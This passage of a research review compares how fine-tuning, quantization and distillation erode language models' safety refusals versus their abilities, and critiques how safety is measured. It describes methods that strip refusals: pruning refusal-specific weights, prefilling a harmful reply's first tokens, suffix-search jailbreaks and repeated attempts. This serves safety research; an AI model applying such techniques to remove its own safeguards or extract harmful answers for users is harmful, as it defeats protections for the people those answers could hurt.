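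The two measures behind the Mistral result count changes differently, so the result is not clear evidence that safety fades first. Xu and colleagues count only refusals that became compliance, while perplexity averages over gains and losses. Dutta and colleagues found that when weights are quantized, individual answers on ability tests can also change a great deal while the average stays stable. Testing whether Mistral's refusals were unusually fragile would require counting how many of its correct answers to ordinary questions became wrong with the 4-bit cache.

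Heavy rounding can also make a model comply with more unsafe requests while refusing more safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A test containing only harmful requests would have missed the increase in refusals of safe ones.

### New biases after rounding

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used a different safety test. They gave three models multiple-choice questions about people's age, religion, race and other traits, with too little information to answer. The right choice was always "unknown", and one of the other two options matched a stereotype. They ran each question five times and counted the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotype but the quantized version did at least once.

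| Model | Perplexity, 4 bits | Newly biased, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits | Newly biased, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.0% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.8% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

Perplexity did not predict which model would become more biased. Qwen2.5 was the most resistant, even though its perplexity rose more than Mistral's. The paper's abstract gives the rise in perplexity at 4 bits as under 3% for all three models, which doesn't match the paper's results for Qwen and Phi.

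Like Xu and colleagues' count of lost refusals, the count of newly biased questions includes only changes for the worse. The quantized models also chose the stereotype less often on questions where the originals had always chosen it, so the net change was smaller. Averaged over the three models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, and correct "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

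It is also unclear whether this is purely a loss of safety. The task is partly a test of comprehension, because a model has to notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer. Rath and Maliakkal believe that rounding weakens a habit of withholding judgement that the models learned in instruction tuning. But a general decline in reading ability could produce some of the same errors, and perplexity is too crude a measure to rule that out.

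### Students that gained skill and lost caution

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that student models from several families got better at the tasks they were distilled on but complied with more harmful requests than before. The students were already instruction-tuned, and the distillation used harmless tasks and LoRA.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with versions that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. It classes two of the training methods, L1 and VeriThinker, as distillation. The table shows scores before and after this training. Safety is the share of 400 harmful requests that got a safe response, and the multilingual test is a version of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages. The last column shows how often a model recognised that a text didn't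 contain the answer to a question.

| Starting model | Method | Safety | Multilingual test | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 68.8 → 58.8% | 65.9 → 68.2% | 75.8 → 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 30.5 → 29.0% | 35.5 → 39.7% | 60.2 → 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | VeriThinker | 30.5 → 29.5% | 35.5 → 25.3% | 60.2 → 62.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 21.5 → 20.3% | 26.2 → 25.7% | 51.0 → 34.6% |

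Qwen3-8B fits the common claim well, since it became less safe and more capable. In a separate test, it also completed 61.7% of the harmful multi-step tasks, up from 55.5%. In the other three cases, safety barely changed, while VeriThinker lowered the multilingual test score by ten points and L1 lowered the smallest model's score on unanswerable questions by 16 points. But those starting models gave safe responses to less than a third of the harmful requests, so they had less safety to lose.

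Some of the change in Qwen3-8B may come from briefer reasoning rather than from what the weights lost. Zeng and colleagues also tested the original model, without further training, with "Be concise" added to its prompt. Its safety score fell from 68.8% to 63.0% and its multilingual score rose from 65.9% to 69.0%. Briefer reasoning alone could therefore account for over half of the ten-point safety loss, although with 400 requests the margin of error is several points.

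### Students that learned caution and lost skill

Distillation can also reduce a student's ability while making it safer, when a teacher's refusals are part of the training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to make three students more resistant to jailbreaks. In their first attempt, jailbreaks succeeded more often and all three students got worse at the maths problems in GSM8K. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, the success rate of jailbreaks fell by 6.7 points in Llama 3 8B and 1.7 points in Qwen3-8B, but rose by 7.0 points in Gemma 2 2B. All three lost about as much maths ability as before.

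*ThinkSafe* (2026) found a similar loss of ability when one reasoning model learned from safety data that another had written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 25.3% in safety from data written by Qwen3-8B. But reasoning declined in every such pairing, including those that did not improve safety. These experiments show that ability can decline when training focuses on something else. They don't show how safety changes as a side effect, since improving it was the goal.

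However, safety and ability can both improve in the same student when the teacher is cautious. In the *Imprinting* experiments, students of the harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B avoided harm more and scored higher on MMLU-Pro than they had before distillation.

### The paired results side by side

Safety fell further than ability most clearly in models that were fine-tuned on a modest amount of general instruction data and otherwise remained usable. Ability fell further than safety in models trained narrowly on code or deliberately on refusals, and in the Llama model after heavy training on general instructions. The quantization studies are harder to interpret because they compared refusals with text quality or perplexity rather than with the accuracy of answers.

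The table shows representative results from each procedure. The verdicts in its last column are rough because refusal rates and ability scores use different scales.

| Procedure and model | Change in ability | Change in safety | Which fell more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 100 general examples, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU −13.6 points | Safe responses −69.2 points | Safety |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 general examples, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU −40.7 points, nearly to chance | Safe responses −65.0 points | Ability, after correction for guessing |
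| LoRA, 5,000 general examples, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU −3.3 points | Safe responses −38.6 points | Safety |
| LoRA, 5,000 general examples, Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU −2.6 points | Safe responses −1.8 points | About equal |
| LoRA on Python problems, Gemma 2 2B | Other tasks −38.2% | Refusals +0.4 points | Ability |
| Preference optimization on legal data, Llama models | Reasoning −1.2%, multilingual about −9% | Refusals −7.1% | Depends on the ability |
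| 4-bit GPTQ weights, Llama 3.2 1B | BERTScore +8.5 points | Refusals −68.2 points | Probably safety |
| 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B | Perplexity +3% | 15.2% of refusals lost | Unclear |
| 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 | Perplexity up to 31 | 1.7% of refusals lost | Ability |
| 3-bit weights, Mistral 7B | Perplexity +10.2% | 17.7% of unbiased answers newly biased | Unclear |
| L1 distillation, Qwen3-8B | Multilingual test +2.3 points | Safe responses −10.0 points | Safety |
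| VeriThinker distillation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Multilingual test −10.2 points | Safe responses −1.0 point | Ability |
| Distillation of simple refusals, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K fell | Successful jailbreaks −6.7 points | Ability |

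## Are refusals stored in a more fragile way than skills?

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge, possibly because the model stores the two differently. Researchers have proposed that refusals depend on very few weights, that they depend on the first words of a reply, and that fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behavior it learned in its much longer earlier training. Losing refusals may instead be ordinary forgetting, in which case a model would lose anything else it learned late and from little data just as quickly.

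### Do refusals depend on very few weights?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusals and little else. They scored how important every weight was for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then removed those that scored high only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

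A drop to 50% accuracy is a bigger loss of ability than it seems. Three of the six tests have two options and three have four, so guessing scores about 37.5%, and a model at 50% has kept only about 60% of its above-chance score. The evidence is cleaner in a variant of the experiment where the researchers removed a few patterns from each weight matrix instead of single weights. The model then answered 71% of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed at 58%.

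The 3% also excludes weights that ordinary instructions need. When Wei and colleagues removed the most important weights for refusals without excluding these, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Refusing therefore relies heavily on weights that the model also uses for ordinary instructions. To show that refusals depend on unusually few weights, someone would have to isolate the weights for another skill, such as translation, in the same way and count them.

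Sparsity doesn't explain the damage from fine-tuning either. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety left this figure unchanged, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusals without changing those weights, perhaps by changing other weights so that the model bypasses them.

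### How much hangs on the first words?

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is the probability that it starts in a compliant way, multiplied by the probability that it then continues:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{compliant start}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{compliant start})$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Suppose the factors are 0.001 and 0.9. If fine-tuning raises the first to 0.5, the model gives a harmful reply 45% of the time, although nothing else about it has changed.

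*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models and their base models differ most in the first few tokens of a reply. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but only to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". However, when the chat model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this, because people don't write examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, and training never penalises a model that always refuses at once for what it would have written later.

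If the first words of a reply determine whether a model refuses, protecting those words during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on three harmless tasks, with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes in the first five tokens of its replies. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests.

| Task | Harmful replies, ordinary training | Harmful replies, first tokens protected | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, first tokens protected |
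|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is good evidence that refusals are fragile in the first few tokens of a response. The weakness varies between models, since a Gemma model lost almost none of its refusals on the same tasks even without protection. The first tokens matter for skills too. Tang and colleagues' voice-command model probably failed at competition maths because it answered everything with a short label. Qi and colleagues didn't test whether protecting the first tokens also protects older skills.

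Safety training can affect later parts of a reply as well as its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages lowered the log-probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply nearly three times as much as standard preference optimization did. A model's internal states can also continue to indicate harm after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal states at that marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly when the marker came later in the reply.

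### Does earlier training pull a model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one, and in their theory a small dataset acts like a weak spring. If $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how far new training moves the model away from that data, then

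$$|D_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

The theory predicts that a model trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data would move 1,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data. It treats all the data as if the model had learned it together, so it ignores the order of training. It also has no term for safety, so the model should move just as far from an equally small dataset of poems.

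The experiments fit this general reading. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones (forwards) and later versions to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. On average, the loss was higher going forwards by about 20% for general instructions, 13% for TruthfulQA and 6% for safety data. If anything, safety training resisted reversal better than the rest, though the texts in the three datasets differ too much to rank them precisely.

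In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers lost their safe behaviour faster. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' result that thousands of extra refusals gave little protection, but it seems to conflict with the spring law, which predicts that more safety data should make safety more durable. The experiment also trained models to do the opposite of what they had learned earlier, which benign fine-tuning doesn't do.

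### Drift into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a mathematical explanation of why harmless training would damage safety. It starts from the idea that a trained behaviour is sensitive to changes in the weights along only a few directions. As with ordinary forgetting, the damage from a small change grows with the square of its length, but only movement along those directions does harm.

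This should make fine-tuning safe. If 1,000 out of a billion directions are sensitive, about a millionth of a random change's squared length lies along them. The argument assumes that a training step for an unrelated task, though not random, also starts out almost independent of the sensitive directions.

The independence doesn't last, because the direction of training changes as the model learns. A small example shows how. Let $w$ be progress on the new task and $s$ the position along a sensitive direction, both starting at zero, and let the new task's loss be

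$$L(w,s) = -w - c\,w s$$

At the start, changing $s$ has no effect on the loss, so training moves only $w$. Once $w$ has grown, raising $s$ lowers the loss as well, and training begins to push on it. After a short time $t$, $w$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. If $\lambda$ is the sensitivity of safety to $s$, the damage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, rather than the factor of four it would be if the task had pushed on $s$ from the beginning. Methods that keep training out of the sensitive directions at the start would not prevent this drift.

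The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but it is not specific to safety. The paper defines a "skill" as giving high probability to a chosen set of answers, and lists medical and factual accuracy as examples alongside refusal. To explain why safety fades first, the researchers would need to show that refusals have more sharply sensitive directions than other skills, or that training on ordinary tasks moves the model further along those directions than along the ones other skills depend on. They measured sensitivity only on safe answers. It was concentrated in a few directions, as they expected, but the paper notes that this is generally true of neural networks.

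They also didn't measure the bending towards sensitive directions, because that would have taken too much computation. Instead they scored how far each finished change overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones, but with LoRA it didn't. The damage isn't inevitable in practice either. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, while LoRA training on the same problems took Llama 3.2 3B from 1.11 to 1.10.

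Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how its weights moved along a "danger direction", which they had obtained by training the model on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first and then slowed, whereas the geometric argument predicts a slow start and then acceleration. This doesn't directly refute the argument, because a danger direction is not the same thing as a sensitive direction. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast movement and then collapsed to below 1. Such a collapse could happen without any special geometry, because refusals with similar margins would all fail at about the same time.

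### Can safety be separated from usefulness?

If safety had its own directions in the weights, a developer could filter harmful changes out of a fine-tuned model and keep the useful ones. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. Their candidates were the strongest directions of the weight change from alignment training. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay in those directions.

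This made the maths models better at maths and the harmful models more harmful than keeping the same number of random directions did. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

They also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the effect of the harmful examples. After they filtered out half of the directions, three Qwen models kept 62%, 33% and 14% of their gain in maths, and 41% to 45% of their increase in harmfulness. On average, the filter removed slightly more of the maths than of the harm. The changes from maths training and harmful training also overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from alignment.

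These results are evidence against the idea that most safety training is stored separately from other abilities. They are compatible with the findings of Wei and colleagues, who found a small separable part only after subtracting everything that refusals share with other abilities. A simple internal signal may still trigger refusals. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal states mediates refusal. Kadadekar found that this direction barely changes under quantization, so the signal can remain in a model even after it stops triggering refusals.

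### Do other late lessons fade as fast?

Some knowledge and skills are also fragile. Zheng and colleagues' model quickly stopped recalling newly learned facts about invented people when it was trained on facts about other invented people. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a large loss in mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 56.6% to 73.0%, but LoRA training on 25,000 coding examples then lowered it to 42.3%. The fall was almost twice the earlier gain, so the coding training must also have damaged or hidden maths ability that the model had before reinforcement learning.

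Guo and colleagues' news experiment, by contrast, suggests that refusals are more fragile. Their Qwen model kept most of what it had just learned about news articles but lost most of its refusals, even after extra safety training. But the two tasks are very different, and an ordinary instruction dataset teaches a model to comply, which conflicts with refusing requests but not with recalling or summarizing news. A fairer comparison would teach a model both to refuse and to follow an arbitrary habit, such as answering questions about plants in verse, using the same number of examples at the same stage of training. Further training on ordinary answers would then conflict with both.

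### Do the same remedies work for both?

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as a previously learned task and applied standard remedies for forgetting. They trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems with LoRA. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, averaged over three tests.

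| Method | Unsafe replies | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC: penalty on changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax: merging after training | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| LwF: keeping internal states close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| DER: replaying safety examples with the safe model's token scores | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Remedies for lost abilities rank in much the same order. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by replaying text and keeping the model's predictions close to its parent's. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a squared penalty on changes to important weights did little.

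DER's success is weak evidence about the cause of the loss, because replaying refusals is also new safety training. When the maths data contained 10% harmful examples, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF gives better evidence because it preserved nearly all the refusals without using any safety examples, although the model did somewhat worse at maths.

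Sabbaghi and colleagues changed the earlier training instead, so that developers who fine-tune the model later don't need a special method. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a model's average reward. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any model within a certain KL divergence could have. In practice, it gives each prompt the score

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

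where $r$ is the reward for an answer and a small $\lambda$ puts more weight on bad answers. Take $\lambda = 0.2$ and two models with an average reward of 0.8. One that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. One that earns 1 four times out of five and otherwise 0 scores only 0.32, because a small shift towards its bad answers would cost it a lot.

They used FRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models for safety. After fine-tuning on general instructions or school maths, these models refused more harmful requests than models with standard training, and the Mistral model learned the maths equally well. They also used FRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths. After further training on code, the model still solved 64.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 42.3% with the standard method, and it coded about as well. The best $\lambda$ was 0.2 for safety and 2 for maths, roughly as their theory predicts, since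 rewards varied about ten times as much in maths.

One method can therefore protect both refusals and a skill. This fits the view that both losses are ordinary forgetting, but keeping a model's behaviour stable could also protect refusals if they were stored in an unusually fragile way. A better test would apply one remedy at one strength to a single model and compare how much of each it preserves. Abro and Tahir came close to this test with a repair that restored nearly equal shares of lost refusals and lost abilities, though only four models had lost refusals.

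### What would settle the question

| Test | If refusals are stored in a more fragile way | If the loss is ordinary forgetting | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights most important for safety | Refusals survive fine-tuning | Refusals still fade | They fade |
| Filter training changes by safety directions | Harm falls much more than usefulness | Both fall together | Both fall together |
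| Protect only the first tokens | Refusals survive, but older skills still fade | Both benefit similarly | Refusals survive; skills untested |
| Teach a habit as late and with as little data as refusals | The habit lasts longer | Both fade equally | Mixed, with no closely matched test |
| Apply one remedy equally to both | It saves different shares | It saves similar shares | Similar shares in one small comparison |

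The results on weights and directions are evidence against the idea that safety is stored separately and in a more fragile way. Refusal does rely on a reply's first words, but other habits that the opening settles, such as language or format, probably do too. Thede and colleagues found that such default behaviours drifted more than knowledge did, which suggests that the important distinction may be between defaults and abilities, with refusal being one of the defaults.

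## How much of the gap comes from the way safety is measured?

Most studies that compare lost safety with lost ability measure safety by refusal rate and ability by scores on exam-style questions. The two tests differ in several ways, so one loss can look larger than the other even when a change to the model weakened both equally.

| | Usual ability test | Usual safety test | Effect on the comparison |
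|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Chosen from a list | Written out | Written answers fail earlier under compression |
| Score from guessing | 25% with four options | No fixed value | Raw accuracy understates the loss of ability |
| What counts | The average | Sometimes the worst of many attempts | More attempts find more failures |
| Prompts | Ordinary questions | Harmful requests, sometimes disguised | The score depends on the strength of the attack |
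| Grading | Fixed answers | Usually another language model | Grading errors can change with the model's style |
| Possible errors | Wrong answers | Harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests | A model can look safer by refusing everything |

These differences can bias the comparison in either direction. Safety looks more fragile when the model has to write out a refusal, but a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe.

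### One loss on four scales

Suppose a derivative's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 74%, and its refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 98% to 88%.

| Scale | Ability | Refusal | Useful for finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −6 | −10 | How many more failures to expect per 100 prompts |
| Share of the parent's score above chance | −10.9% | −10.2% | How much of the parent's trait is gone |
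| Number of failures | 1.3 times as many | 6 times as many | How much more often failures occur than before |
| Shift in the average margin | −0.23 | −0.88 | How hard the change pushed on each behaviour |

Refusal loses more points than ability, but ability loses slightly more on the second scale, because only 55 of the parent's 80 ability points were above chance and 6 of those 55 are gone. The second scale best fits the question of heritability.

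The third scale depends heavily on the starting point. Harmful answers rise sixfold, from 2% to 12%, but a rise from 0.2% to 1.2% would also be sixfold and would lower the refusal rate by only one point.

The fourth scale assumes that the margins between right and wrong behaviour follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the change to the model shifts them all equally. A fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 88% then means that the average margin fell from 2.05 to 1.17. Ability, corrected for guessing, falls from 73.3% to 65.3%, which takes a much smaller shift. That shift would have lowered the refusal rate only to 96.6%. If the assumption holds, a 10-point fall from near 100% suggests a large shift in the refusal margins, but the studies discussed here do not test the assumption.

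### What counts as a safe answer?

The second scale also assumed that a model with no safety left would score zero, but the lowest score depends on the grading. A model that writes only nonsense never refuses, yet its answers are harmless. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) checked 91,090 answers to harmful requests for explicit refusals and also graded them with Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of these, Llama Guard rated the answer safe although it contained no explicit refusal.

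Llama Guard can also rate meaningless replies as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-no questions often answered the harmful requests with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe, so models that had lost ability appeared to have become less safe.

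The results also depended on when safety was tested. On the four datasets with checkable answers, safety generally got worse during the first two passes over the data and then improved. The final version was usually the most accurate, so a developer would probably release that one. By the end of training, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model had become more harmful on average.

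A fairer safety score would cover both kinds of error, for example by averaging the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones accepted. A model that refuses everything scores 50% on this measure, as does one that refuses nothing, so 50% can serve as the floor. Suppose the parent in the example accepted 95% of harmless requests and the derivative accepts 98%. The combined score then falls from 96.5% to 93%. Measured from the floor, that is a loss of 7.5%, which is smaller than the loss of ability. Weighting the two errors equally is debatable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that papers on defences against attacks rarely report refusals of harmless requests consistently.

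Ability tests often include solved examples as help, and Guo and colleagues tried giving similar help with refusals. They took their Llama model with extra safety training, after it had been fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, and started its replies with an apology such as "I'm sorry". Harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is a poor test of how much of the model's ability to refuse survived fine-tuning, because a similar opening also worked on Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training.

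### How much do scores vary from run to run?

Common safety tests have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, and some researchers use as few as 40 of them. MMLU has over 15,000 questions. If we treat the two runs in the worked example as independent samples, the 10-point fall in refusals would have a margin of error of about 7 points with 100 prompts, and the 6-point fall in accuracy would have a margin of about 1 point with 15,000 questions.

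In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety scores depend on details that should not matter. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca and the same number from Dolly, a similar collection. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect things like the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. Further runs on answers that the Llama model had written itself brought the total to 150 models. They tested each model on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and another language model judged whether it had fulfilled them.

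In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Testing a single model several times also gave different scores. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one seed could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

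Still, in every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning on the original dataset raised the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. The direction of the change was therefore more reliable than its size. It is less clear how safe the parent models were before fine-tuning, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning.

An unchanged model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A language model sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers in more than one class. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%.

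Between 5% and 12% of the requests got answers in different classes when repeated at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable word and should give identical answers. This happened partly because of tiny calculation differences on the graphics processors and partly because the judge was inconsistent. A study that counts refusals lost after quantization will count some of this noise as damage unless it also runs the parent model twice.

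When tests use disguised prompts, the template that formats the conversation can affect the results more than quantization does. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with a method that searches for a string of characters to add to each harmful request. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 8 lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 71%, while changing only the template raised it from 77% to 85%.

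### How reliable are automatic judges?

Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a harmful share of

$$m = s h + f(1-h)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for the parent and the derivative, the reported rise is the true rise multiplied by $s - f$. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, a true rise of 10 points is reported as 8.5 points. Error rates that are the same for both models therefore make a loss of safety look smaller, and they cannot make one appear where there is none.

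A judge can create a false loss of safety only if its error rates change when the model is fine-tuned. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer, and 2% of answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning. If the new answers look odd and $f$, the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged as harmful, rises from 1% to 10%, the reported share of harmful answers rises from about 3% to 12%.

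There is evidence that judges' error rates change with the model being judged. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found that the judges' verdicts differed by up to 24% for particular models, although all four models in that comparison descended from Mistral 7B. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Fine-tuning often changes a model's tone, so such a judge may mistake a change in tone for a change in safety. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

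Different judges also give different scores for the same answers. Larsen had two judges label 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but one labeled 87.0% of the full set as refusals and the other 80.4%. That 6.6-point gap could be mistaken for a loss of safety if a study took the parent model's score from one paper and the derivative's from another that used a different judge.

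*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human raters. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four models, both directly and with various attacks, and had people rate 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper gives 1,437 as 78%, but its description of the ratings fits 22%). The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average these judges did only slightly better than guessing. On some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

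Judges' coin-flip accuracy on this sample may not apply to a whole safety test, because every answer in the sample had already triggered one judge. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that judges recognise easily. One of the attacks also tries up to 10,000 variants of a prompt, which creates many chances for a false alarm. Studies of fine-tuned models more often send each request once or a few times, and judges are probably more accurate there. Still, the result is a good reason to have people check a sample of the answers that a judge labels harmful.

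### What an average can hide

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, argue that developers should limit how many safety examples get much worse, and not just the average change. They measure the change for example $i$ by the fall $\Delta\ell_i$ in the log-probability of a safe answer. Suppose the average fall must stay below 0.1. If 95 of 100 examples stay the same and the other five fall by 1.9, the average is 0.095, which meets the limit. Yet the safe answer has become almost seven times less probable in those five cases. They therefore propose the condition

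$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest acceptable fall, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. The sum counts the examples whose fall exceeds $\tau$.

If no example improves, a limit on the average fall also limits how many examples can fall a lot. With an average fall of 0.1, at most 10% of the examples can fall by 1 or more. But if some safe answers become more probable, these gains offset the losses, and the average no longer limits how many examples fall that far. New right answers can offset forgotten ones in an ability score in the same way.

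Averaging over tests can also hide large differences. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical data and found that it refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Researchers who used only one of these tests could have judged the model fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on which one they chose.

Refusal rates also don't measure how harmful the remaining answers are. When Fraser and colleagues asked their models for insults, a Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy and a Mistral model produced a stream of abuse, but the judge counted both requests as fulfilled. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. It then fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards, but some of its answers were more toxic.

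Someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the worked example, ten attempts would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 18% for the parent and from 12% to 72% for the derivative, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 54. This is one extreme. At the other, the derivative always answers the same 12% of requests and refuses the rest, so asking again changes nothing. Larsen's results lie in between. In 13% of model-request pairs, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully, though most requests always got the same kind of answer.

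### What measurement cannot explain

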